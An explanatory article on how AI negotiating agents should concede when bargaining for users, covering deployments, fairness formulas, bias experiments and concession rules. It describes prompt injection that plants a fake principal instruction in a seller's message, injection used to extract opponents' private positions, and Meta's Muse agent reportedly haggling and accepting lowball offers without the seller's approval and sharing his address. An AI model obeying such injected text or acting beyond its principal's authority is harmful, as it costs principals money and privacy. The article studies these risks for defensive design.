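# How AI Agents Should Concede When Negotiating for Their Users

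## Agents that bargain for people, and honest disagreement about a fair price

An AI negotiating agent is a program that makes, accepts and refuses offers for someone else. Recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can haggle in ordinary prose with a person or another program, by email or in a marketplace chat. An agent needs a policy for when to concede and by how much. It will lose deals its user would have been glad to have if it never concedes, and pay too much if it concedes whenever it is pressed. The choice is hardest when the other side sincerely disagrees about what price is fair.

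### Where agents already bargain

Some AI agents that buy supplies for firms already close deals alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart uses one to agree replenishment terms with suppliers of frequently purchased, low-margin items, and no human approves the result. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still approves the final agreement. Revilla and Saenz class the systems at the telecoms firms Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom as semi-autonomous, because the software can adjust prices within set limits but people keep the critical decisions. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone alike as running AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms. Practice may have changed between the two reports, but the earlier one is more precise about who makes the decisions.

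Car buyers can hire an agent too. CarEdge, an American company, sells one that emails and texts dealers on a buyer's behalf. By September 2025 customers had used it more than 10,000 times, at an average saving of over $1,000 and about five hours, according to Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025). (Those are the company's own figures.)

In the best-known case from resale, Meta's agent Muse agreed to sell a keyboard in Toronto without the seller's knowledge, within a week of its US release on September 22, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, describes how the buyer agreed a price on Facebook Marketplace, received an address, waited outside for 20 minutes with his wife and daughter, and gave up on the purchase when nobody came out. He thought he had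 been writing to the seller, Matt Robb. Press coverage, such as Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026), rightly treated this as a privacy failure. But Robb also objected to how Muse conceded, complaining that it had haggled without asking him and had accepted lowball offers.

None of this applies to most online shopping, where prices are fixed. Practical Ecommerce lists eBay offers, Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist among the places where people still bargain.

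Developers have started to ask how such agents should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let agents trade books for its employees in *Project Swap* (2026). According to a Financial Times report relayed by Colliander in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), Anthropic has also asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side. Another summary of the report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic is weighing how wary an agent should be of an AI on the other side, and wants it to be sceptical but not paranoid. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

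### The bicycle

The person or firm an agent works for is its *principal*. The word comes from economics, where the principal-agent problem is the risk that someone acting for you has different interests, as Baumann explains in the thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An AI system that bargains for a principal is a *delegate agent*, and the party on the other side, human or AI, is the *counterpart*. In Toronto, Robb was the principal, Muse was the delegate agent, and the man outside the building was the counterpart.

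Suppose a buyer would pay at most $100 for a second-hand bicycle, and the seller would take no less than $40. These figures are their *reservation values*, the worst deal each would still prefer to no deal. An agent that agrees to a price beyond its principal's reservation value leaves the principal worse off than if it had walked away, and this does happen. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900, a "discount" on the usual $1,000.

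Reservation values depend on the *no-deal outcome*, which is what each party has if the talks fail. Here the buyer keeps the money and has no bicycle, and the seller keeps the bicycle. If the buyer could get an equally good bicycle next door for $85, their limit would no longer be $100.

*Surplus* is the gain from a deal compared with the no-deal outcome. At a price *p* between $40 and $100, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 40. These gains always add up to $60, so the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it.

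The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals from which no change could help one party without hurting the other. When price is the only thing to settle, every price from $40 to $100 lies on it. Suppose the seller also has a lock that is worth $15 to the buyer and $5 to the seller. Selling the bicycle alone for $70 gives each side a gain of $30, while selling the bicycle and lock together for $77 gives the buyer $38 and the seller $32. Both do better with the lock included, so the $70 deal is no longer on the frontier. Baumann argues that agents with partly conflicting interests should at least reach the frontier where they can, since otherwise they miss an easy gain. When only the bicycle is for sale, following this advice just means making a deal, which is sound but doesn't settle the price.

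The agents disagree about which price is fair. The buyer's agent thinks it is $70, which splits the gain equally, and the seller's agent thinks it is $82, the going rate for similar bicycles. A party's *fair point* is the split it believes to be fair.

| Outcome | Why an agent might think it fair | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $70 | Equal split of the $60 | $30 | $30 |
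| Sale at $82 | Going rate for similar bicycles | $18 | $42 |
| No deal | | $0 | $0 |

(A careful reader may object that if similar bicycles sell for $82, the buyer could get one at that price and the seller could find a buyer at that price, and then neither would have the reservation value given above. That would be right if trading elsewhere cost nothing. Suppose instead that the seller moves abroad on Friday, and that the other bicycles are all several towns away.)

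Both views are defensible. The buyer's agent can argue that the $60 exists only if both parties agree, so neither has a special claim to more than half. The seller's agent can reply that other people get $82 for the same bicycle, and that being in a hurry is no reason to deserve less. When the parties sincerely hold different fair points, rather than inventing them to gain an advantage, they have an *honest disagreement*. Both could know about the $40 and the $100 and still disagree about which price is fair. Baumann makes the general point that even when every payoff is known, an outcome that one agent considers fair and cooperative can look to the other like exploitation. Theorists also have formal fairness rules that give different results for the same negotiation.

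The buyer's agent chooses its next move using its *concession policy*, the rule that determines when it moves toward the counterpart, how far, and in response to what. One policy might be to open at $55 and go up $3 a round until it reaches $70. Another might be to accept any price that the seller supports with evidence of the going rate. A policy is *exploitable* if a counterpart gains against it by demanding more, pretending, stalling or manipulating. Both policies are exploitable to some degree. A seller can get a better offer from the first every round just by waiting, and can do well against the second by looking for evidence that supports a high price.

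### Four sellers who all say that $82 is fair

So far the seller's side has been sincere. But the buyer's agent could receive the message "$82 is fair" from at least four different counterparts.

One seller looked up similar bicycles, found that they sell for $82, and believes that price is fair. This seller would feel cheated at $70 and may well turn it down, even though accepting would leave them $30 better off than keeping the bicycle.

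Another seller cites the going rate without believing that it makes a price fair. It would accept $70 without resentment, but it appeals to fairness because that has worked before. If similar bicycles had been selling for $60, it would have argued for an equal split instead.

A third lies about a number and leaves the principle alone. It accepts that the parties should split the gain equally, and then claims that it could not possibly take less than $64. Halfway between $64 and $100 is $82. This is an awkward case for the buyer's agent, because the seller has adopted the agent's own idea of fairness and fed it a false reservation value. (The trick needs a good guess at the buyer's $100. "What's the lowest you'll take?" is one of the questions that Kinchlow, in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (2026), recalls from his own years of selling on Marketplace, and buyers' agents can expect the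 same question in reverse.)

The last one targets the agent itself. Its message might include a fake instruction from the buyer that approves $82 and tells the agent to close today. This is prompt injection, in which a language model mistakes outside text for a command. In a large negotiation competition that PYMNTS describes, one entrant used it to trick opposing agents into revealing their private positions.

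An agent that knew which of these it faced could choose its response fairly easily. With the sincere seller, it could look for a price between $70 and $82, since a modest concession might save a deal worth having. It could hold at $70 against the pretender, ask the third seller for proof of the $64, and ignore the injected text and probably tell its principal about it. But the agent has only the message to go on, and that can be the same in all four cases.

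Only the seller knows whether they believe their price is fair and what they would really accept, so the agent can't easily tell a sincere seller from one who is pretending. Baumann notes that agents whose interests conflict have an incentive to conceal or misrepresent such things. The agent can check some claims, such as whether bicycles like this one really sell for $82. This check is worth doing because it catches a seller who made the figure up, but a sincere seller and a pretender can both quote the same true figure. Eloquence is little help when the counterpart is a language model, which can easily produce a heartfelt paragraph about the going rate.

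Behaviour is better evidence than words. A seller who walks away from $70 gives up $30, a loss that discourages pretending. But the agent only gets this evidence when it loses the deal. The evidence isn't conclusive either, because a pretender who expects to meet the same agent again may walk away once or twice so that the agent believes them later.

### When one policy bargains for thousands of people

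One model with one set of instructions may bargain for a great many people, which gives others far more chance to study its habits than those of a person haggling over one bicycle. The Guardian reported that Muse had 3 million downloads within days of its release. A car dealer who answers a CarEdge inquiry today is likely to get another, and can notice what worked.

Suppose a seller wants to know the most a buyer's agent will pay, and can restart the talks under a new name each time. If the limit is a whole-dollar amount between $70 and $100, the seller can find it in five attempts by asking for a price in the middle of the remaining range and seeing whether the agent gives in. The limit applies only to that buyer, but the seller also learns what makes the agent give in, for instance that it holds firm against complaints but concedes at the third mention of market prices. That knowledge applies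 to every other buyer who uses the same agent, and the seller can share it, sell it, or build it into a program.

The incentive grows with the number of copies of the agent. A seller who talks one buyer's agent up from $70 to $82 gains $12, which hardly justifies an evening of experiments. The same gain across 10,000 negotiations, the number CarEdge gave for its agent, comes to $120,000.

Agents may also become easier to recognise. CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, told Kern in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (2026) that he expects shopping agents to identify themselves. He pointed to a protocol from Sierra and Meta that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. He argues that dealers will welcome this because each agent brings a real customer. He may be right, though he has a commercial interest because his company sells such an agent. A dealer who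 can tell whose agent is writing can also better guess which policy the agent follows.

Scale does help the agent's operator, who can learn from thousands of counterparts. Revilla and Saenz report that the AI at Maersk got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Every principal who uses an agent can also benefit from what counterparts learn about it. If sellers find out that invented fairness claims don't win concessions from that agent, they have less reason to make them.

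### Lost deals and rewarded demands

So a concession policy can fail in two ways. It can lose deals, as when the buyer's agent insists on $70, the sincere seller insists on $82, and they don't make a deal even though either price would have left both better off. It can also reward high demands. If the agent pays $82 to a seller who would have taken $70, that seller and anyone watching learn to ask for $82 next time, or to try $90.

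Suppose, as a simplification, that when the buyer's agent holds at $70, every sincere seller leaves and all other sellers accept. Let *q* be the share of sincere sellers among those who say "$82 is fair". If the agent always pays $82, the buyer gains $18 each time. If it always holds, the buyer gains $30 from each insincere seller and nothing from the sincere ones, an average of 30 × (1 − *q*). Holding is therefore better on average only when *q* is below 40%.

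Real sellers don't fit this model so neatly, but the larger problem is that *q* changes in response to how the agent bargains. If an agent pays the higher price because most claims are sincere, sellers can profit by faking them, and as more do, *q* falls until paying the higher price is a mistake. Looking at one deal at a time misses this effect. On that view, the agent should accept $82 because it beats no deal by $18, but it should also accept $99 because that still beats no deal.

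PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an extreme case of the second failure. An AI agent ran a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and the journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and eventually its whole stock. The journalists were playfully trying to break it, so the episode is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would do the same. But it does show how much an agent can concede when people lose nothing by pushing and sometimes gain from it.

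How bad each failure is depends partly on whose interests one considers. A lost deal costs the two parties $60 between them, while a rewarded demand only moves $12 from the buyer to the seller. Someone who cared only about the combined gain from this one sale would tell the agent to pay, but the buyer might object to losing $12. Rewarding demands eventually reduces the combined gain too, because sellers who have learned that demands work will sooner or later ask $95 of a buyer whose limit is $90, and the deal will fail. Baumann therefore asks that agents resist exploitation without letting cooperation collapse whenever two parties have different ideas of what is fair.

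## Why honest bargainers disagree: fairness rules, self-serving judgement and private information

In the simplest economic model of haggling, which Autor (2006) explains in the MIT lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the parties agree at once. A buyer and a seller take turns making offers, and only a fraction δ of the surplus remains after each round of delay. Each can calculate what the other would accept, so the seller opens with an offer that the buyer accepts. The seller's share is 1/(1 + δ), or about 53% if a round of delay destroys a tenth of the surplus, and it approaches one half as the loss from delay shrinks.

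Real bargainers strike, sue and walk away. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) cites a study of asbestos lawsuits in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs. The simple model assumes that each party knows what a deal is worth to the other, and that neither cares whether the split is fair. Without those assumptions, two honest bargainers can fail to agree.

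### Formulas for a fair split

Economists have derived several different rules for a fair split from general principles. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the main ones. In the table, *u* is a party's payoff from a deal, *d* is its payoff if there is no deal, and *m* is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other party no worse off than no deal.

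The last column applies each formula to an example. Two shops, A and B, can save $100 a day by sharing a delivery van. They can divide the saving as they like, except that B is a charity whose grant limits its share to $60. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

| Solution | The efficient deal it selects | A and B get |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The one with the largest product (*u*A − *d*A) × (*u*B − *d*B) | $50 and $50 |
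| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The one where (*u*A − *d*A) / (*u*B − *d*B) = (*m*A − *d*A) / (*m*B − *d*B) | $62.50 and $37.50 |
| Egalitarian | The one with the largest value of min(*u*A − *d*A, *u*B − *d*B) | $50 and $50 |

Shop A can defend the Kalai-Smorodinsky split by pointing out that it gives each shop 62.5% of the most it could have hoped for, which was $100 for A and $60 for B. Shop B can reply that the cap only removes deals in which B gets more than $60, which nobody was proposing, and that without the cap all three formulas would give an equal split. B's reply appeals to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the choice.

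John Nash proved in 1950 that only his solution satisfies that principle together with three others. The deal has to be on the Pareto frontier. The rule has to be impartial, so that swapping the parties' positions swaps their payoffs. And changing the units or the zero point in which one party's payoffs are measured mustn't change which deal the rule selects. (The proof assumes that the possible payoffs form a convex set, which they do if the parties can also agree to toss a coin between deals.)

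These conditions seem hard to reject, but they can leave one party worse off when better deals become available. Suppose the efficient deals run in straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0), with A's payoff first. Nash's solution gives each party 75. Now suppose new opportunities push the frontier outwards, so that it runs in a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), so B loses 5 even though every earlier deal is still possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would instead raise both parties to about 77.

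*Resource monotonicity* is the principle that an improvement in the available deals should leave nobody worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution guarantees this only when each party's best possible payoff stays the same, as it did in the frontier example. If the charity's cap rose from $60 to $100, shop A's share would fall from $62.50 to $50. Stastny and colleagues therefore overstate when they credit the solution with resource monotonicity.

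Under the egalitarian solution, nobody loses when the options improve, but the deal it selects depends on the units. If someone measured B's gains in half-dollars, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would select the same deals as before, while the egalitarian one would give A $66.67 and B $33.33. With money, everybody can agree to count in dollars. But if the question is how much $10 matters to a poor seller and to a rich buyer, somebody has to choose an exchange rate between two people's welfare, and sensible people choose different ones.

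An agent that follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and an agent that follows Nash can both give principled reasons and still lose $100 a day over a difference of $12.50. There is also more room for disagreement than the formulas suggest. In the bicycle sale, all three give $70 because each party could gain at most $60. The seller's $82 is based on what other people pay for bicycles, which none of the formulas includes.

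### Reading the same case from two sides

When several rules are defensible, people tend to be persuaded by the one that benefits them most. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early demonstration by Messick and Sentis. Subjects were told that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and were asked what someone who had worked ten hours should get. The same hourly rate would give $35.71. Subjects who had worked the ten hours themselves thought they should get $35.24 on average, but when the other person had worked the ten hours, the average was $30.29.

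The best-known evidence comes from a mock lawsuit that Babcock, Loewenstein and various co-authors ran several times in the 1990s. A motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision in Texas. One student plays the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows the other has read them. Before negotiating, each student guesses what a judge awarded on the same evidence and writes down the settlement a neutral third party would consider fair.

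Autor describes the rest of the procedure for the 1995 version. The pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar. They submitted bids every five minutes, settled at the midpoint if the bids overlapped, and otherwise paid $5,000 each in legal fees. If they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and each side's fees came to $25,000. In hindsight, any immediate settlement between $5,560 and $55,560 would have left both sides better off than going to the judge.

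In the first study, from 1993, the plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement was on average $17,709 higher than the defendants', according to the review by McAdams (1998). That gap is more than half of what the judge awarded. Their guesses at the award differed by $14,527. The gap in fairness judgements predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap in guesses did. The size of the legal fees did not significantly affect how often pairs settled.

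The 1995 experiment varied when students learned their roles, to rule out the possibility that the pairs with the largest gaps simply contained stubborn people who would have failed to settle anyway. Some students learned their role before reading the case, and others only after reading it and writing down their two figures. In McAdams's account, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles first, and 6% when they learned them afterwards. The two sides disagreed about the fair settlement only when they had known their roles while reading. The students had no reason to misstate their private answers, so their roles seem to have influenced how they took in the evidence.

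The effect may be smaller than those figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing the role first made settlement less frequent again, but by much less. Hippel and Hoeppner regard the replication as successful, even though their Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the difference of 22 percentage points is not a reliable basis for planning.

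Role bias can also develop after people have read the materials. Spamann (2024) describes a mock Supreme Court argument in which over 50% of the law students on the petitioner's side predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under 20% of those on the respondent's side. The gap was larger among students who learned their side half an hour before the argument than among those who learned it five days before, when they had not yet begun reading. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bias arises only when people know their side as they read. Preparing to argue a case may be enough to cause it.

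Outside the laboratory, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report a similar bias in contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers had asked both sides which other districts were relevant comparisons. This is much like asking which bicycles count as similar to the one for sale, and it shows how even an appeal to the going rate leaves room for bias. (The evidence is weaker than the experiments', since, as Autor notes, negotiators may answer such a survey strategically.)

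Telling people about the bias doesn't help. Babcock and colleagues report that students who had heard about it expected their counterpart to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Having students write down the weaknesses of their own case did help. Among 49 pairs of MBA students, 35% of those who didn't do this exercise failed to settle, against 4% of those who did. The average gap between the two sides' guesses at the judge's award was $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it.

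But the exercise seems to reduce only the gap between the two sides' predictions of what a judge will do, not the gap between their views of what is fair. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave the case to 468 law students, with the sums raised by half for inflation, and told them that they were one side's lawyer. The two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were $16,351 apart without the exercise and $15,684 apart with it, although the gap in their predictions of the award vanished. The fairness question differed slightly from the earlier one, since it asked what the students themselves considered fair and didn't mention a neutral third party. It is arguably the better question here, because people turn down offers based on their own view of fairness.

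These students were bargaining for somebody else, as a delegate agent does, yet they still adopted their client's view of fairness. A delegate agent's instructions may already contain this bias, because a principal who writes "don't pay more than is fair, which is about $70" has probably judged fairness from the buyer's side. A developer could borrow the 1995 design and have a model estimate a fair price from the evidence before it learns which side it represents. The experiments tested only people, so the results may not carry over to language models.

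Sincerity is weak evidence that a claim is right. A seller who says they would feel cheated at $70 may be telling the truth, but as the buyer they might have thought $70 generous.

### Limits that only one side knows

Two people who apply the same fairness rule without bias can still arrive at different prices, because each knows only their own reservation value. A bicycle seller who reaches $82 by splitting the gain above a $64 limit may be telling the truth about that limit.

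It would be convenient if some cleverer way of negotiating made honesty pay and still closed every worthwhile deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that there isn't one, provided that:

- one seller has a single indivisible item, and there is one possible buyer;
- each party knows its own reservation value, but knows only the probability distribution of the other's;
- the two values are independent of each other, and each could fall anywhere within some range;
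- the ranges overlap, so that neither party can be sure beforehand whether a deal is worth making;
- both parties care only about their own expected gain in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither party would gain by departing alone) that meets three requirements: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, neither party expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. The theorem also covers haggling in fluent prose, because one could replace any negotiation with a machine that takes each party's reported limit and plays that party's strategy.

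One scheme removes the incentive to lie but needs outside money. The buyer tells a broker the most they would pay, and the seller tells the broker the least they would accept. If the buyer's figure is higher, the buyer pays the seller's figure and the seller receives the buyer's figure. Each party's report affects whether the deal happens but not the price that party pays or receives, so neither gains by lying. But if the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $40, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $100, and the broker has to supply the other $60, which equals the entire surplus from the trade.

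The broker can't recover the money with an entry fee if both limits can be anything from $0 to $100. A buyer whose limit is close to $0 expects to gain almost nothing and would stay away if charged a fee, and the broker can't base the fee on a limit it doesn't know. Any other scheme that closes every worthwhile deal, and that both parties would willingly join, runs an expected deficit at least as large.

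How many worthwhile deals must fail depends on how the buyer's and seller's limits are distributed. If each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure closes a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. It loses about 44% of the worthwhile deals but only about 16% of the total surplus, because the lost deals are the ones with the least to gain.

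Sealed bids like those in the mock lawsuit can achieve this. Each party writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the relevant equilibrium, a buyer with a limit of $60 bids $48.33 and a seller with a limit of $40 asks for $51.67. They don't trade, and they lose a gain of $20 only because each left some room to bargain.

The theorem implies that no pair of concession policies can close every worthwhile deal and also give both principals reason to keep them. A buyer's agent could close every worthwhile deal by announcing its principal's limit and accepting any price up to it, but the counterpart would then take the whole surplus, and the principal would soon want a different agent. An occasional lost deal therefore doesn't prove that a policy is bad, and a policy that never loses a worthwhile deal should raise some suspicion that it concedes too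 much.

The theorem's conditions matter. If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below $50 and the buyer's is above it, a fixed price of $50 closes every deal. The theorem also assumes that the parties can claim whatever they like, so a limit that the counterpart could verify would change the problem, which is a reason to ask the seller for proof of the $64.

### Learning agents that follow different norms

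Different fairness rules can prevent a deal even when nothing is private and nobody is biased. Stastny and colleagues showed this with agents that knew each other's payoffs exactly. They had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on what counts as fair.

They first sort games by what makes cooperation hard. In a *social dilemma*, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is one obvious way to cooperate, but each player is tempted to cheat. A *coordination problem* has several efficient equilibria, and the players have to settle on the same one. A *bargaining problem* is a coordination problem in which the players prefer different equilibria. These categories can overlap, since players may be tempted to cheat and also disagree about what cooperation means.

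Three small games illustrate the distinctions. In each, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing if they choose differently.

| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

In pure coordination there is nothing to argue about. In the symmetric game the players want different concerts, but they can toss a coin, and every impartial rule recommends that. The asymmetric game has no such answer. Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4, so a *utilitarian* rule, which maximises the sum of payoffs, selects it. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, so the egalitarian rule selects that. A coin toss gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the largest product and is therefore Nash's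 solution. (It is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.)

Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases in which separately trained agents follow incompatible rules of this kind. They exclude demands that no impartial rule would support. If the two efficient outcomes gave the players 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no such rule would favour the second, and a player who held out for it would just be uncooperative. Before treating a demand as an honest disagreement, an agent can therefore ask whether any impartial rule supports it, a test that a demand of $99 for the bicycle would probably fail.

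The experiments used two kinds of learning agent. The first, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishment when it detects that the other player has defected. Its designer defines cooperation by choosing a *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for both players together. Some agents maximised the sum of payoffs, while others were inequality-averse and maximised that sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards. The second kind, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), has no explicit welfare function, but takes into account how its own changes will affect what the other player learns.

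These agents played two social dilemmas and two asymmetric bargaining problems. One bargaining problem was a repeated version of the 4-and-1 concert game. The other took place on a grid where coins appear in pairs. Both players must step on a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff but favours one player. A rule that takes inequality into account would sometimes let the other player take a disagreement coin.

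Agents that had trained together did well in all four games. Agents that had trained separately usually still cooperated when paired in the social dilemmas. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse if both had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. The LOLA agents failed in the same way in the concert game, because some pairs had learned to go to Bach and others to Stravinsky.

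The tit-for-tat agents failed differently in the two bargaining problems. In the concert game, they could respond only to cheating and didn't classify their disagreement as cheating, so each kept going to its own concert. In the coin game, an agent would see the other take a coin that an impartial rule allowed, mistake this for defection, and punish it. A delegate agent that treats every unwelcome fairness claim as manipulation would make the same error. Baumann notes that forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can outperform the strict version because they keep one defection from starting a chain of retaliation. Forgiveness seems even more valuable when the other agent hasn't actually defected.

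### What flexibility costs

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* policies. They define a norm as a way of behaving, a rule for detecting departures from it, and a punishment for those departures. A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. In their version, the designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the agent sees that the other player is following a different function from the set, it draws again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no function in the set would explain.

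In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. In the coin game, where the two players' positions differ, a utilitarian agent in one position scored 0.82 with another utilitarian and 0.12 with an inequality-averse agent, where 1 is the best possible score. The same utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with an agent that accepted either function, so one flexible agent was enough to recover most of the gain.

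But the flexible agent gets a worse deal in return for avoiding disagreement. If it accepts either welfare function and its counterpart accepts only one, they use the counterpart's. The counterpart gains this advantage without lying, simply because it can't use the other function.

The concert game shows what this does to the principals' choice of agent. Suppose that the player who prefers Bach can send either a fixed agent, which accepts only the utilitarian rule, or a flexible one. The player who prefers Stravinsky can send an agent that accepts only the egalitarian rule, or a flexible one. Two flexible agents that draw at random will settle on each concert about half the time. Leaving out the few rounds they need to find each other, the average payoffs are as follows, with the Bach player's first:

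| | Stravinsky player sends a flexible agent | Stravinsky player sends a fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach player sends a flexible agent** | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| **Bach player sends a fixed agent** | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each player does better with a flexible agent when the counterpart's agent is fixed, but with a fixed agent when the counterpart's is flexible. Stastny and colleagues say that adding welfare functions to an agent's set leaves neither side worse off. That is true if the counterpart is fixed, but in the table a Bach player who switches from a fixed agent to a flexible one against a flexible counterpart drops from 4 to 3. So each principal has a reason to commit to a fixed agent first and let the other side adapt, and if both do so, they get nothing.

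Stastny and colleagues also argue more generally that the trade-off is unavoidable. They consider two rules, each of which forms an equilibrium when both players follow it, and suppose that each player insists on the rule that favours them. The Bach player then can't average more than 2, the payoff from accepting the egalitarian rule. If insisting on Bach earned more than 2 against an egalitarian agent, the Bach player in an egalitarian pair would gain by switching to it, so the pair wouldn't be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the Stravinsky player can't average more than 1. At best, then, the two get 2 and 1, a lower total than either concert would give them. A policy can do better against the other side's rule only if it isn't part of an equilibrium, and then someone can exploit it.

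Two insistent agents may do far worse than that upper limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that two policies, each optimal under a different welfare function, can end up punishing each other forever in repeated games that meet a few further conditions. This can happen whenever one of the policies responds to any departure from its rule by punishing forever.

A real bargaining agent has a harder job than the agents in these experiments. Those agents knew each other's rewards, and the flexible ones had a short list of welfare functions to check behaviour against. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that principals may have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. If they don't, a seller with no principle can pass for one with a fixed principle. The agent can still choose a middle course between adapting completely and refusing completely, by following rules that penalise unfair demands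 without always rejecting them. Such rules would change the payoffs in the table, because a fixed agent would no longer get its full 4 from a flexible one.

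## Proposed rules for conceding without rewarding unfair demands

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule between giving in to every fairness claim and refusing them all. An agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the counterpart also gets less than it would have from the deal the agent considers fair. A counterpart who sincerely disagrees about what is fair can still make a deal, but nobody should gain by pretending to disagree.

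### Conceding only when the counterpart loses too

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. The players can read each other's programs, which lets them make binding agreements. The first player thinks full cooperation is fair.

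| Outcome | First player | Counterpart | First player's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 12 | 12 | Accept as fair |
| Counterpart defects in one round | 9 | 14 | Refuse |
| The split the counterpart thinks fair | 11 | 13 | Refuse |
| A worse deal for both | 10 | 11 | Accept |
| Talks fail and both always defect | 8 | 8 | |

Accepting 9 and 14 would earn the first player 1 more than letting the talks fail, but a counterpart who could predict this would never offer anything better. The offer of 11 and 13 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the counterpart would get 13 for disagreeing and only 12 for agreeing.

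If the first player gets 10 and the counterpart gets 11, the counterpart has less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing with the first player about what is fair, so the first player isn't rewarding it for disagreeing. The counterpart can accept for the same reason, because it considers 11 for the first player and 13 for itself fair, and the first player is getting only 10. Each thinks the deal is unfair to itself, but each gets more than 8.

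To apply the rule, an agent lists deals that start at its fair point and get worse for both sides with each step, such as payoffs of 100 and 100, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The counterpart does the same from its own fair point, and they look for a deal that both lists allow. The list should stop if the deals become too lopsided, and it shouldn't depend on the counterpart in a way that rewards skewed claims. Yudkowsky assumes a fair point rather than deriving one, so a designer still has to choose a formula for it, such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

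In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. The first player would get 11 and the counterpart 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Neither can raise its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness, since that only affects the other player's payoff. Another commenter pointed out that the counterpart gets 12 however little it thinks the first player deserves, so slight spite or a small error could greatly reduce the first player's payoff. Under Yudkowsky's list, the counterpart has a small reason to be generous, because its own payoff falls as the first player's does.

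The rule needs an addition to work for the bicycle sale, because no price is worse for both parties than $70. The buyer's agent could ask the seller to waste some effort, such as by delivering the bicycle to the far side of town and back, or it could leave the sale partly to chance.

### Accepting an unfair price some of the time

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who always prefers something to nothing will accept $1, so a proposer who knows this will offer $1. According to *ultimatum game*, an online article on decision theory, Yudkowsky suggested in private discussion that a responder should always accept offers it considers fair and accept lower ones only some of the time. The probability should leave the proposer with slightly less, on average, than a fair offer would.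 If $5 is fair, the responder accepts $4 with 83% probability, so the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32.

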